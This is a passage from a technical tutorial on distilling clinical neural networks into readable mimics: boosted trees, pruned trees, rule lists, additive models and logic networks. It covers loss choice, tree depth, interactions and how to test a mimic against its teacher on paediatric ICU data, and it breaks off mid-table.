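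The number of trees matters more when doctors are meant to read the mimic, because each tree makes it longer. In the simulation, a learning rate of 0.25 needed about half as many trees as 0.125 and raised the error by only 0.02. Extra trees also bring diminishing returns. In the six-patient example, 10 trees close 65% of the distance to the network's predictions, 22 close 90% and 44 close 99%. Real data need more trees, since no single tree can capture all the differences between hundreds of patients, but the returns diminish in the same general way. The next section discusses how small a readable mimic should be.

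Even a much larger mimic does not always match its teacher. Tanna, Bouarour and colleagues (2026), in *Pocket Foundation Models*, fitted up to 300 trees of depth 6 to a teacher's out-of-fold labels on 153 datasets, only some of them medical. Each tree can have 64 leaves, so a mimic can have up to 19,200 leaves instead of 800. The mimics had an average AUC of 0.882, compared with 0.908 for the teacher. The mimic did slightly better than the teacher on a dataset with 9 inputs (0.774 against 0.766) but worse on one with 1,558 inputs (0.950 against 0.972).

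### Depth and interactions

Two inputs interact when the effect of one depends on the value of the other. A tree with a single split uses only one input, so a sum of such trees is a sum of separate curves, one per input. This sum cannot represent an interaction, however many trees it includes.

Suppose a network predicts a risk of 0.42 for children who have both high airway pressure and acidic blood, and 0.02 for all other children. If the four possible combinations are equally common, the closest that one-split trees can come is:

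| Child has | Network | One-split trees |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.02 | −0.08 |
| High pressure only | 0.02 | 0.12 |
| Acidic blood only | 0.02 | 0.12 |
| Both | 0.42 | 0.32 |

A single tree of depth 2 reproduces the network's predictions exactly. The errors of the one-split trees are easy to miss because they average zero in each group defined by a single input (children with high pressure, normal pressure, acidic blood or normal blood). The analyst can see them only by averaging the residuals over combinations of two inputs.

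Each path in a tree of depth 3 tests at most three inputs, so the original settings allow interactions among three inputs but not four, however many trees are added together. Patterns over time can quickly exceed this limit because the flattened record has a separate column for each variable on each day. "Pressure rose on each of four days" involves four columns, and so does "high pressure and acidic blood on two days running". A mimic of depth 3 can only approximate a recurrent network that responds to such patterns.

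Deeper trees do not always fit better. Friedman fitted boosted trees of five sizes to 100 randomly generated functions, most of which combined a few inputs at a time. On average, trees with 2 leaves had errors 23.2% higher than the best size for each function, and trees with 3 leaves had errors 16.4% higher. For trees with 6, 11 and 21 leaves, the errors were 2.4%, 2.2% and 3.7% higher. The smallest trees gave the best fit for eight of the functions, presumably those with little interaction. The analyst seldom knows in advance how strongly a network combines its inputs, so it makes sense to try depths of 1, 2, 3 and perhaps 4, and compare the errors on held-out patients.

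### Choosing the loss

Squared error on probabilities is simple to use, and a leaf value of 0.05 means five percentage points. But the sum of the trees can fall below 0 or above 1, as the risk of −0.08 in the last table shows. Deeper trees fix that case, but a new patient with an unusual combination of values may still receive several large negative corrections. The analyst can check for this problem by counting the held-out predictions outside the range 0 to 1. Raising the negative predictions to 0 makes them valid probabilities, but it implies a zero risk of death and erases any difference between those patients.

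A negative leaf value is valid in a boosted tree because it is a correction to a running total, not a risk in itself. Che and colleagues show a tree from one of their mimics whose leaves run from −0.106 to 0.554, and they call these values prediction scores. The value of −0.106 lowers the predicted risk.

Squared error on probabilities also neglects differences among low risks. Suppose a leaf holds equal numbers of patients with soft labels of 0.001 and 0.01, and another holds equal numbers with 0.4 and 0.5. The average cost per patient of failing to separate them depends on the loss:

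| Loss | 0.001 and 0.01 together | 0.4 and 0.5 together |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error on probabilities | 0.00002 | 0.0025 |
| Cross-entropy | 0.0021 | 0.0051 |
| Squared error on log-odds | 1.34 | 0.041 |

With squared error on probabilities, separating the second pair reduces the error over 120 times as much as separating the first. With squared error on log-odds, separating the first pair reduces it over 30 times as much as separating the second. A tenfold difference between low risks may matter when choosing which children can safely leave intensive care, but it hardly matters when looking for the sickest. If the mimic has missed these small differences in probability, a plot of its risks against the network's on logarithmic axes will show nearly the same mimic risk for patients whom the network ranks far apart.

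In *Do Deep Nets Really Need to be Deep?*, Ba and Caruana (2014) trained their small networks on the teacher's raw scores before conversion to probabilities. They found that this worked better than using squared error on probabilities or a loss closely related to cross-entropy. *YASENN* (2018), which describes how to explain networks with ensembles of trees, recommends raw scores because converting several scores to probabilities loses information and because copying the exponential in that conversion takes many deep trees.

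No information is lost with a single yes-or-no outcome, because the risk and its log-odds determine each other, but the other reason still applies. Suppose a network starts from log-odds of −3 and adds 1.5 for high pressure and 1.5 for acidic blood. One-split trees can copy this perfectly on the log-odds scale. As probabilities, the risks are 0.05 with neither problem, 0.18 with one and 0.50 with both. The second problem adds more than twice as much risk as the first, so the mimic needs trees of depth 2 on the probability scale.

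Log-odds targets have their own drawbacks. A soft label of exactly 0 has log-odds of minus infinity, so the analyst must first set a floor, such as 0.001. Averaging log-odds can also pull the predicted risk well below the average risk, as in the earlier example of a leaf with two very different risks.

In practice the distortion may be small. In their health study, Tanna and colleagues fitted tree mimics to log-odds and measured the average gap between predicted risks and observed frequencies on 12 datasets. The gap was about 0.06 for the mimics, 0.053 to 0.056 for the teachers, and 0.09 for directly fitted trees. However, the mimic did much worse than its teacher on a kidney-disease dataset with three outcome classes, with an AUC of 0.749 compared with 0.985. They attribute this to fitting the trees by regression and suggest a loss designed for several classes.

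Cross-entropy is a middle course. The trees add up to log-odds $F$, which the analyst converts to a risk $p = 1/(1+e^{-F})$, and the loss compares this risk with the soft label:

$$L = -s\log p - (1-s)\log(1-p), \qquad -\frac{\partial L}{\partial F} = s - p$$

The negative gradient is once more the plain difference between soft label and predicted risk. What changes is the leaf value, which for a leaf $R$ becomes approximately

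$$\frac{\sum_{i\in R}(s_i - p_i)}{\sum_{i\in R} p_i(1-p_i)}$$

Friedman derives an equivalent version for recorded outcomes. Predicted risks stay between 0 and 1. If a leaf holds one patient with a soft label of 0.01 and another with 0.5, repeated boosting rounds bring their shared prediction to the true average of 0.255. If the software accepts only 0-or-1 outcomes with this loss, the analyst can enter each patient twice, as a death with weight $s$ and as a survivor with weight $1-s$.

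When every risk in a leaf is close to 0, the small denominator can make the leaf's value too large. If a leaf holds one patient with a current prediction of 0.001 and a soft label of 0.05, its value is 49. Adding even a tenth of that moves the prediction to 0.12, well past the label. A minimum leaf size makes such jumps rarer. Corrections in log-odds are also harder for doctors to interpret, since a correction of 0.5 raises a risk of 0.5 to 0.62 but a risk of 0.02 only to 0.03.

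Cross-entropy is the best default of the three losses for a mimic whose predicted risks doctors will use. Squared error on probabilities is adequate when few of the network's predicted risks are near 0 or 1, and it gives the trees the most readable leaf values.

### Smooth curves become steps

A tree gives the same value to everyone in a leaf, so any sum of trees changes in jumps. More trees usually mean more and smaller jumps, but the data limit where the jumps can usefully fall. In the six-patient example, the third patient has a soft label of 0.2 and the fourth 0.6. Suppose the network's risk rises in a straight line between them. A well-fitted mimic stays at 0.2 until its threshold, typically halfway between the two patients, and then jumps to 0.6. Just below the threshold, the network predicts almost 0.4 and the mimic 0.2. Adding a patient between the two, labelled by the network, would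 help reduce this error, but another thousand trees would not, because they would have no patient there to fit.

The mimic's predicted risk stops changing with a variable once that variable passes its highest or lowest value in the training data. If the highest airway pressure in those data is 30, the mimic gives a child with a pressure of 38 the same risk as an otherwise identical child with a pressure of 30, even if the network's predicted risk keeps rising.

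The steps in a boosted-tree model's predictions do little harm to average accuracy. Friedman compared boosted trees with MARS, which fits continuous curves, on 100 smooth functions. Their average absolute errors were similar. The boosted trees made fewer very large errors and fewer very small ones, and Friedman concluded that the steps were not a serious disadvantage. The steps also make the mimic robust to extreme input values, which can cause large errors in a continuous curve.

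Patients near a threshold are the ones harmed, because their predicted risk may jump after a trivial change in a measurement. To check for this, the analyst can take one real patient, vary one input in small increments, and plot both models' predictions. If the mimic's predictions change in steps where the network's change smoothly, the mimic introduced the thresholds.

### When to stop adding trees

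Error on the training labels falls with almost every added tree, so the analyst cannot use it to decide when to stop adding trees. The analyst needs a held-out set of patients, separate from the final test set, and has to decide what to measure on it.

Che used AUC on a validation set to decide when to stop adding trees, with a maximum of 100. AUC doesn't measure whether the predicted risks are the right size, so it can keep improving after they have started to get less accurate. In one of Friedman's simulations with yes-or-no outcomes and a learning rate of 0.5, the predicted probabilities were best after 80 trees, while the share of wrong classifications was lowest after 371. That share is not AUC, but it is also unaffected by how far a risk is from the truth, as long as the risk stays on the same side of the cut-off.

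AUC is also noisy when deaths are few. If the analyst held out 64 of the 318 Los Angeles children available for training, the held-out set would include about 13 deaths, and an AUC near 0.78 would have a standard error of about 0.08. Comparing mimics of different sizes on the same children cancels some of this noise, but the differences in AUC between mimics with 60 and 80 trees are also small.

A better check is the loss used for fitting, measured against soft labels for held-out patients. Every patient then contributes a graded target, and the loss depends on the size of the risks as well as their order. The labels must come from a network that did not train on those patients. This is the right criterion for a mimic that will explain the network. If the mimic will replace the network, log-loss against the recorded outcomes fits that purpose better, and it is preferable when the held-out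 group includes hundreds of deaths. With only a dozen deaths, soft labels give a more stable measure, although they carry over any bias in the network.

Analysts usually stop adding trees after a run of them brings no improvement, then return to the best point. Tanna and colleagues waited for 30 such trees. This rule is off by default in scikit-learn, which builds all 100 trees unless the analyst changes the setting. When the rule is on, scikit-learn by default sets aside a tenth of the training patients, only 32 of 318 children. With so few, it is safer to repeat the fit over five folds, average the held-out error at each number of trees, and refit to all the training patients with the number that had the lowest average error.

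## Choosing a mimic small enough to read

With the original settings, a boosted mimic can have 100 trees of 8 leaves each, or 800 leaves in total. A doctor working out one child's risk by hand would have to make 300 comparisons, three in each tree, and then scale and add up 100 leaf values. The 800 leaves are also too many to read as a single rule. Che and colleagues illustrate a mimic by showing only its most important tree. That tree gives an idea of the patterns the mimic uses, but it does not explain any child's predicted risk.

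### Following a model or summarising it

*Beyond Sparsity* (Wu, Hughes and colleagues, 2018) calls a model human-simulable if a person can take a patient's measurements, work through every calculation and reach the prediction in a reasonable time. A tree with a few splits meets this test. A hundred boosted trees together do not, although each would alone, so people have to rely on summaries such as feature importance. A summary may rank airway pressure first without showing at what level pressure matters, or for which children.

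Vidal and Ferry (2026), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, similarly distinguish transparency from explainability. People can inspect a transparent model directly, whereas explanations typically come from another algorithm and can be misleading or unstable. By that standard, a mimic with 800 leaves solves only part of the original problem, because it still needs explaining.

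Vidal and Ferry treat simplicity as a practical proxy for transparency, but simplicity can be measured in several ways. Wu and colleagues use average path length, the average number of splits a patient passes through before reaching a leaf. They prefer it to the total number of splits because an accurate tree may have short paths for most patients and long ones for a few unusual cases. If nine in ten patients reach a leaf after 2 splits and the rest after 10, the average is only 2.8. Average path length suits a doctor checking one patient's prediction, but a committee approving the whole model has to read every branch, so the number of leaves matters more to them.

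Readability also depends on the inputs. If a tree with only three leaves splits on PRISM, a paediatric mortality score in the Los Angeles data, a doctor still has to know what went into the score.

### A single tree

Che and colleagues also fitted single trees to the soft labels. For predicting mortality, these trees had AUCs of 0.668 to 0.714, while boosted mimics had AUCs of 0.738 to 0.779. The boosted mimic did better for all six sets of soft labels, by 0.024 to 0.089, although the smallest gap could be chance because the AUCs had standard deviations of about 0.08 across test runs. A tree fitted directly to the hard labels had an AUC of only 0.597.

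The teacher seems to have improved the single trees a great deal, but the directly fitted tree was a weak baseline. Che and colleagues grew it until all the children in each leaf had the same outcome. Such a tree overfits its training patients and predicts a risk of exactly 0 or 1 for everyone.

All-or-nothing predictions by themselves lower a tree's AUC, because a child who died and a child who survived count as half a correct ranking when their predicted risks are the same. The AUC of such a tree is the average of the share of deaths it flags and the share of survivors it clears. If it flags 35% of the children who die and clears 84% of those who survive, its AUC is (0.35 + 0.84)/2 = 0.595, and 60% of the pairs are ties. A tree fitted to soft labels breaks most of these ties because its leaves have graded risks, but so would the leaves of a tree fitted directly to the outcomes with at least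 20 children in each leaf. A fair test would compare two trees of the same size, one fitted to soft labels and one to hard labels. Che and colleagues do not report this comparison.

Their single-tree mimics may not have been small either. The paper gives no separate size limit for them. If Che and colleagues also grew these trees until the leaves were pure, almost every child would have a separate leaf, because two children rarely have identical soft labels. With about 318 children in the training set, some paths would need at least nine splits, since eight levels of splits lead to at most 256 leaves. A doctor could still follow one child's path, but reading the whole tree would take a long time. The AUCs of around 0.7 are therefore a poor guide to the performance of a tree with 8 or 16 leaves.

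To get a tree of readable size, the analyst can limit its depth, require a minimum number of patients per leaf, or prune it. Pruning starts from a large tree and cuts branches to minimise

$$\sum_i \big(s_i - F(x_i)\big)^2 + \alpha L$$

where $s_i$ is the soft label, $F(x_i)$ the tree's prediction and $L$ the number of leaves. A branch survives only if it reduces the squared error by more than $\alpha$ for each leaf it adds. The analyst tries several values of $\alpha$ and compares the errors on held-out patients.

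A tree with 8 leaves can give only 8 different risks, however many the network outputs. Trees are also inefficient at adding up separate effects. Suppose a network adds 0.1 to the risk for each of five warning signs. Adding the outputs of five one-split trees copies this exactly with 10 leaves in total, but a single tree needs $2^5 = 32$ leaves because it must test all five signs along every branch.

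Putting a linear model in each leaf, instead of a single number, recovers some of what is lost by keeping the tree small. *Interpreting Random Forests* (Mairhöfer, Krause and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 ways to approximate a random forest on 11 simulations and 67 benchmark datasets. SLIM, a method that grows trees with linear models in their leaves, did best overall on the regression tasks. Fitting a mimic to soft labels is also a regression task, even when the outcome is death or survival, because soft labels are continuous. However, the teacher in this comparison was a random forest, so the result may not carry over to a deep network. The method that best matched the forest's predictions was also not always the best at reproducing which variables the forest used.

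Mairhöfer and colleagues also warn that the standard tree algorithm tends to favour inputs with many possible thresholds. In intensive care, it would favour blood gases over yes-or-no diagnoses. Some alternatives choose each input with a statistical test and stop splitting when no test is significant. This stopping rule works less well with artificial patients, because generating more of them can make almost any difference significant, and the tree keeps growing.

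### Merging the trees exactly

An analyst could merge the boosted mimic into one tree that gives the same prediction for every possible patient, instead of fitting a new small tree. In 2020, Vidal and Schiffer published an algorithm that finds the smallest tree with the same behaviour as an ensemble. Vidal and Ferry count compressing a model without changing its behaviour among the tasks that combinatorial optimisation can handle, but caution that many such problems are NP-hard, meaning no known method solves every large case quickly.

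Even with unlimited computing time, the smallest single tree that exactly matches a sum of trees may be enormous. For example, a model might add the outputs of 20 one-split trees, each on a different input. Every input changes the total, whatever the values of the others, so each path in the merged tree has to test all 20. If every combination can occur, the merged tree has $2^{20}$ leaves, or just over a million. The original trees have only 40 leaves between them, and a doctor could use them as a list of 20 items to add up.

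The merged tree can be smaller if it only has to reproduce a yes-or-no classification, because a path can stop once the result is settled. With three equal votes, two matching votes settle the result, so 6 leaves are enough instead of 8. With 21 equal votes, the smallest tree still has 705,432 leaves. Exact conversion is therefore worth trying only on a small ensemble with few inputs. The merged tree also differs from the network wherever the boosted mimic does.

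### Training the network so that a small tree can follow it

Wu and colleagues approached the problem from the other side and changed the network. Several networks may predict equally well while differing in how easily a tree can imitate them. Their method, tree regularisation, steers training towards a network that is easy to imitate by minimising

$$\sum_n \text{loss}(y_n, \hat y_n) + \lambda\,\Omega(W)$$

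where $W$ stands for the network's weights. To compute the penalty $\Omega(W)$, they turn the network's predictions into yes-or-no answers, fit a decision tree to these answers and measure its average path length. A larger $\lambda$ favours networks that need shorter trees.

Training adjusts weights by following gradients, but the path length of a fitted tree has no useful gradient. Wu and colleagues therefore train a second, small network to estimate the path length from the main network's weights. They train it on pairs of weights and measured path lengths, some collected as the main network trains and some generated from random weights. The main network's training then uses the gradient of this estimate.

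The first test of the method used 500 points on either side of a parabola, with some labels flipped to encourage overfitting. Among networks that a tree could imitate with an average path length below 5, those trained with the new penalty had higher AUCs than those trained with ordinary penalties on the size of the weights. The new penalty gave those networks stepped decision boundaries, which a tree can copy with a few splits.

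Wu and colleagues then applied tree regularisation to recurrent networks for patients with sepsis in intensive care and for patients with HIV. In 2018, they reported that these networks were easier to simulate than networks with ordinary weight penalties and no less accurate. Standalone decision trees were noticeably less accurate.

The hospital can use this method only while it can still train the network, so the method cannot explain a network already in use. The penalty also depends on yes-or-no predictions, so a short tree may miss differences in risk between children on the same side of the cut-off. If the network will be a teacher that supplies soft labels, the penalty would need to use a tree fitted to the predicted risks.

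### A short list of rules

Every path from the top of a tree to a node is a rule, such as "on a ventilator and more than 16 diagnoses". A boosted ensemble contains thousands of them, many of which overlap. Liu, Mazumder and Radchenko (2025), in *Extracting Interpretable Models from Tree Ensembles*, select a few and give them new weights. If $r_k$ holds the predictions of rule $k$ for all patients, they minimise

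$$\frac12\Big\|y - \sum_k w_k r_k\Big\|^2 + \frac{1}{2\gamma}\sum_k w_k^2$$

with at most $K$ of the weights $w_k$ different from zero. The second term keeps the weights from becoming too large. The method may stop a rule partway down its tree, which drops the later conditions, but it may not choose both a rule and a longer version of it from the same tree. The analyst can also limit the total number of conditions instead of the number of rules, so that ten short rules cost less than ten long ones.

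Liu and colleagues tested the method on 21,023 intensive-care admissions of adults in MIMIC-III, a public database. They predicted length of stay from 217 inputs, most of them measurements and treatments from the first 24 hours. Here R² is the share of the variance in the recorded lengths of stay that a model explains:

| Model | R² on test patients |
|---|---|
| Lasso, a linear model that drops most inputs | 0.19 |
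| Single decision tree | 0.21 |
| 10 extracted rules | 0.31 |
| 1,000 boosted trees of depth 3 | 0.32 |

The ten rules form a scorecard. A doctor starts from the average stay and adds the days for each rule that applies. Suppose a patient meets three of the rules:

| Rule | Days added |
|---|---|
| Ventilated, more than 8 diagnosis groups, more than 9 tidal-volume readings | 2.93 |
| Ventilated, not in the cardiac surgery unit, no non-invasive ventilation | 2.35 |
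| Ventilated, more than 16 diagnosis groups, no pressure-support ventilation | 3.05 |
| Total | 8.33 |

The predicted stay is 8.33 days longer than average. Ventilation appears in all three rules, so a doctor who reads only the first would underestimate how much the model relies on it.

A doctor reading a ten-line card could also notice a questionable input that they might easily miss among 1,000 trees. For example, Liu and colleagues describe the number of diagnosis groups as a measure taken at admission, but hospitals often assign diagnosis codes for billing after discharge, and a longer stay leaves more time for diagnoses to accumulate. If the codes came from billing records, the model would be using information from after the first day.

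The result held across 25 regression datasets, where sets of ten rules typically had an R² about 10% lower than the full ensemble. At every size from 5 to 30 rules, the extracted rules also generally predicted better than small single trees trained to imitate the ensemble. This is the best available reason to prefer a rule list to a pruned tree, although the method's developers ran the tests and used only continuous outcomes.

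Liu and colleagues fit the weights to recorded outcomes, so their rule set is not a full mimic, and their R² values measure accuracy on the recorded stays rather than fidelity to the network. An analyst can make the rule set a full mimic by fitting the weights to the network's soft labels instead.

### Separate curves with a few interactions

Rules change the prediction in steps. An additive model uses a curve for each input instead, and can include a few terms that combine inputs:

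$$g(\text{risk}) = \beta + \sum_j f_j(x_j) + \sum_{I} f_I(x_I)$$

For a yes-or-no outcome, $g$ converts the risk to log-odds. Each $f_j$ is a curve a doctor can view on a plot, and each $f_I$ is an interaction between two or more inputs. The hard part is choosing the interactions. The 109 inputs in the Los Angeles data form 5,886 pairs and 209,934 groups of three, and nobody would read more than a handful of these.

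Jia, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Selecting Feature Interactions for Generalized Additive Models by Distilling Foundation Models*, use a teacher to choose which interactions to include in an additive model. Their teacher is a tabular foundation model, the kind of pretrained network that Tanna and colleagues also distilled. For each case, they hide different combinations of inputs and record how the teacher's prediction changes. From these changes they estimate which groups of up to three inputs have a joint effect beyond their separate effects. They then add the groups that appear most often across all cases to the additive model.

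The analyst takes only the list of interactions from the teacher and fits the curves to the recorded outcomes. This protects the curves from errors in the teacher's predicted risks, but the finished model may not resemble the teacher. To explain the teacher, the analyst would have to take the curves from it too, by fitting them to its soft labels.

Jia and colleagues compared nine ways of choosing interactions on 79 small datasets and ranked them on each one. With one interaction allowed on the regression tasks, their method had an average rank of 1.82 by mean absolute error, compared with 3.56 for the standard greedy method. With eight interactions, the ranks were 4.23 and 4.91. On the classification tasks, their method ranked better by AUC with up to four interactions, but the greedy method ranked better with five and six. The teacher's guidance is therefore most useful when the model can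 include very few interactions, as in a readable mimic, although ranks do not measure how much accuracy improved.

The choice of interactions is also somewhat unstable. When Jia and colleagues allowed 400 queries to the teacher instead of 500, two of the eight interactions changed on average. All the datasets had fewer than ten inputs. An analyst with an intensive-care record of 109 inputs would have to reduce that number first, because a model with 109 curves is no easier to read than a large set of trees.

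### A separate linear model for each patient

A linear model is easy to check but usually too simple to copy a network across all patients. It may be accurate enough for patients with similar risk. *Interpretable AI with local distillation* (Craig, Huang and Panigrahi, 2026) therefore fits a new linear model for each patient who needs a prediction.

For a new patient $x^*$, the method first gives each past patient a weight that depends on how close the teacher's two predictions are. A past patient whose prediction differs by one standard deviation has 37% of the weight of one with the same prediction. At two standard deviations, it is 2%. The method then finds the coefficients $\beta$ that minimise

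$$\frac12\sum_j S_j\,(y_j - x_j^\top\beta)^2 + \frac{\mu}{2\sqrt{n_{\text{eff}}}}\,(t^* - x^{*\top}\beta)^2 + \lambda\|\beta\|_1$$

The first term fits the recorded outcomes $y_j$ of past patients, with weights $S_j$. The second pulls the result towards $t^*$, the teacher's prediction for the new patient. This pull weakens as the effective number of similar patients, $n_{\text{eff}}$, rises, and grows with $\mu$, which measures how much better the teacher predicts than an ordinary linear model. If the teacher is no better, the method uses the linear model for everyone. The last term sets many coefficients to zero.

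The local models were more accurate than a single lasso on all 17 regression datasets, and they typically recovered 94% of the teacher's improvement over the lasso. Craig and colleagues also predicted the activity of the BRCA1 gene in breast tumours from 17,322 other genes. The lasso had an R² of 0.58, while the teacher and the local models both reached 0.67.

The typical local model in that study used 94 genes, which is still a lot to read. To find out which were reliable, Craig and colleagues added a little random noise and refitted each model 100 times. Typically, only 15 genes appeared in at least 90 of the 100 fits. A doctor who read all 94 as the reasons for a prediction would mostly be reading genes that a little noise could remove from the model.

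These models have three drawbacks in a hospital. Each fit requires the teacher's prediction for the new patient, so the hospital has to keep the network running. The models also judge patients as similar by their predicted risk. A child with failing lungs and a child with a severe infection may both have a predicted risk of 0.4, and each would then affect the other's explanation. Finally, a committee has no overall model to approve in advance.

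### Networks of logic gates

A differentiable logic network replaces the weighted sums of an ordinary network with operations such as AND, OR and NOT. It uses thresholds to turn measurements into yes-or-no conditions, combines these through layers of gates, then counts votes for each outcome. During training, the gates take values between 0 and 1 so that gradients can adjust them. Afterwards, they become strict logic. In *Knowledge Distillation from Neural Networks to Differentiable Logic Networks*, Suh and Jha (2026) train such networks on a mixture of recorded outcomes and a teacher's soft labels.

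One study tested four versions of a mimic learning procedure on 20 datasets, many of them medical, and measured accuracy averaged over the outcome classes. On a liver dataset, the best version raised accuracy from 59.4% to 74.9%. On a stroke dataset, all four versions did worse than training without a teacher. Picking the best of four versions for each dataset makes the method look more dependable than it is. The version with the best average rank beat training without a teacher on 11 datasets, tied on 2 and did worse on 7.

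Suh and Jha trace one prediction by hand, for a patient in a hepatitis C dataset. The network uses 4 of the 12 available inputs and classifies the patient as diseased by 8 votes to 7. The conditions behind the votes for disease are an alkaline phosphatase above 40.62 units per litre, an aspartate aminotransferase of at most 55.09 and a gamma-glutamyl transferase of at most 36.22. Suh and Jha present this as a successful explanation, but the trace is useful mainly because it makes it easy to see that the model counts low values of the last two enzymes as evidence of disease. Both enzymes normally rise when the liver is damaged, so a doctor would have good reason to question the model.

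The distilled logic networks needed between 9 and 1,908 operations per prediction, depending on the dataset and version. A narrow vote such as 8 to 7 gives only a rough idea of risk, so these networks suit classification better than graded risk prediction.

### Picking a size

The analyst can fit smaller models of increasing size to the same soft labels and compare them with the full boosted mimic. Plotting held-out error against size usually shows where extra rules or leaves stop helping. On a dataset of wind measurements, Liu and colleagues found that accuracy rose steeply up to 16 rules and hardly at all after that.

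If the mimic will replace the network and predict a graded risk, a list of 10 to 20 rules is the most promising starting point, because a doctor can check the whole list and any patient's total. A pruned tree is simpler still, and is preferable if it predicts about as well. If neither comes close to the boosted mimic, the analyst has to decide whether the extra accuracy justifies using a model that people can only summarise.

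| Mimic | Size | What it can express | What a clinician can check by hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees | Up to 800 leaves | Many small steps, with interactions of up to three inputs | One tree at a time |
| Pruned tree | About 8 to 16 leaves | One risk per leaf | The whole model and any patient's path |
| Tree with linear models in its leaves | A few leaves, each with its own coefficients | Different straight-line effects in each subgroup | A patient's subgroup and weighted sum |
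| Exactly merged tree | Possibly over a million leaves | The same as the original ensemble | One path, which may be long |
| Rule list | About 10 to 25 rules | Overlapping steps that add up | Every rule and any patient's total |
| Additive model | One curve per input and a few interactions | Any curve, but only the chosen interactions | Each curve, and a patient's total read from the plots |
| Local linear models | One weighted sum per patient | Effects that change with the predicted risk | One patient's sum, but no overall model |
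| Logic network | From about ten to nearly 2,000 operations | Combinations of yes-or-no conditions | The conditions and votes, if the network is small |

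## Testing whether the mimic predicts as well as the network

The test needs to compare three models on patients that none of them was trained on: the network, the mimic, and a model of the mimic's kind fitted directly to the outcomes. The third matters because a mimic can predict almost as well as the network without having gained anything from it. Suppose the network has an AUC of 0.80 and a boosted-tree mimic has 0.79. If boosted trees fitted directly to the outcomes also reach 0.79, the analyst could have skipped the network.

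All three should predict for the same held-out patients, with the same inputs where possible and the same effort spent on choosing settings. A useful summary is the share of the teacher's lead that the mimic keeps:

$$\text{share kept} = \frac{\text{AUC}_{\text{mimic}} - \text{AUC}_{\text{direct}}}{\text{AUC}_{\text{teacher}} - \text{AUC}_{\text{direct}}}$$

If direct trees score 0.75 in the example, the teacher leads them by 0.05 and the mimic leads them by 0.04, so the mimic retains 80% of the teacher's lead. If direct trees score 0.79, the mimic retains none of it. When the teacher's lead is very small, this percentage is unstable, and the plain differences in score are more informative.

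Papers often report retention instead, which is the mimic's AUC divided by the teacher's. Retention is 99% in both versions of the example. It can also make a poor mimic look better than it is, since random guessing, with an AUC of 0.5, has a retention of 62.5% when the teacher's AUC is 0.80.

### The founding experiment

Che and colleagues used five-fold cross-validation. They divided the 398 children into five groups, trained on four and tested on the fifth, and rotated until every child had been in the test group once. They did this five times, with a new random division each time, which gave 25 test results per model. Each test group had about 80 children, of whom about 16 had died.

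The comparison used three networks: the plain network, the LSTM, and a stacked denoising autoencoder. The autoencoder first learns to reconstruct patients' records from copies with some values hidden, then learns to predict the outcome. Each network supplied soft labels both directly and through a helper logistic regression, giving six teachers and six mimics. Boosted trees fitted directly to the outcomes had an AUC of 0.723 for mortality and 0.763 for ventilator-free days.

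| Source of the soft labels | Mortality: teacher | Mortality: mimic | Ventilator-free days: teacher | Ventilator-free days: mimic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 0.729 | 0.757 | 0.776 | 0.784 |
| Autoencoder | 0.731 | 0.738 | 0.721 | 0.719 |
| LSTM | 0.773 | 0.767 | 0.772 | 0.736 |
| Plain network with helper | 0.730 | 0.767 | 0.776 | 0.786 |
| Autoencoder with helper | 0.746 | 0.779 | 0.782 | 0.782 |
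| LSTM with helper | 0.766 | 0.756 | 0.767 | 0.752 |

The paper concludes that the mimics obtain "similar or better performance" than the deep networks. The mortality results support this. Four mimics scored 0.007 to 0.037 higher than the networks they imitate, and the two LSTM mimics scored 0.006 and 0.010 lower. All six scored higher than the directly fitted trees.

The mimics did less well on the ventilator task. The LSTM's mimic scored 0.036 lower than the LSTM itself, and it was one of three mimics that scored below the directly fitted trees. The six mimics averaged 0.760, slightly less than the direct trees' 0.763, so a mimic picked at random would not be expected to improve on fitting the trees directly. Logistic regression, which needs no teacher and has one weight per input, also scored 0.760.

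*Interpretable Deep Models for ICU Outcome Prediction* overstates its results in two places. It says the mimics "always improve upon" the plain network and the autoencoder, but on the ventilator task the autoencoder's mimic scored 0.7194 against the autoencoder's 0.7211, and with the helper the two tied. These differences are trivial, but they are not improvements. It also says that deep models beat the standard methods on both tasks, although the autoencoder's 0.721 for ventilator-free days was below logistic regression and direct trees. The abstract makes an even stronger claim, that the method outperforms state-of-the-art approaches.

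### How much 80 deaths can show

The AUCs varied between test groups with standard deviations of 0.04 to 0.08. Chance alone would produce about that much variation, since an AUC of 0.78 measured on 16 deaths and 64 survivors has a standard error of about 0.07. Repeating the division five times averages out the effect of any particular division, but it adds no new children. Even with all 80 deaths, the standard error is about 0.03, so the best mimic's 0.779 is compatible with a true AUC from about 0.72 to 0.84.

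Differences between models are less uncertain than the AUCs themselves, because every model faced the same children. Che and colleagues give no spread for the differences, so any estimate needs an assumption. Suppose two models' AUCs have a correlation of 0.8 across the 25 test groups. For the best mortality mimic and the direct trees, the difference then has a standard deviation of about 0.041. Dividing by $\sqrt{25}$ would give a standard error of 0.008, but that treats the 25 results as independent when their training sets overlap heavily. A standard correction adds the ratio of test to training children, here one to four:

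$$\text{SE} = 0.041 \times \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{25} + \tfrac{1}{4}} \approx 0.022$$

By this estimate, the best mortality mimic leads the direct trees by 0.056, or about 2.5 standard errors, and leads the LSTM, the best network, by 0.007, or about 0.3 standard errors. For ventilator-free days, the best mimic leads the direct trees by 0.023, or 1.2 standard errors. The experiment therefore provides some evidence that mimics predict death better than direct trees do, but almost none on whether mimics are better or worse than the networks.

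The mortality result should also be adjusted downward, because the best of the six mimics was identified from their test scores. If all six were equally good and each score had an independent error of 0.015, the highest score would on average be 0.019 above the group's mean by chance. The observed highest score was 0.018 above the mean. The average mimic's lead of 0.037 over the direct trees is a fairer figure. An analyst can avoid the problem by choosing the teacher in advance, or by choosing it on validation patients within each training set.

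With so few deaths, a test could miss a real difference between the mimic and the network, so failing to detect one doesn't show that they predict equally well. An analyst who wants to claim that they perform similarly should first state the largest acceptable loss, for example 0.02 in AUC, and then check whether the confidence interval rules out a larger loss. Under the assumptions above, ruling out a loss greater than 0.02 would take at least five times as many patients, or around 2,000 children with 400 deaths, and more than that for a good chance of a clear answer.

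Finally, the direct trees had the same settings as the mimics, which may have made the comparison unfair. Hard labels are noisier than soft ones, so trees fitted to them usually need larger leaves or earlier stopping. Settings chosen for hard labels might have closed part of the gap.

### The LSTM and the static inputs

The LSTM received only the daily measurements, while the direct trees also had diagnoses, demographics and severity scores. Che and colleagues reran the trees without the static inputs, which permits a like-for-like comparison:

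| Daily inputs only | Mortality | Ventilator-free days |
|---|---|---|
| Direct trees | 0.720 | 0.742 |
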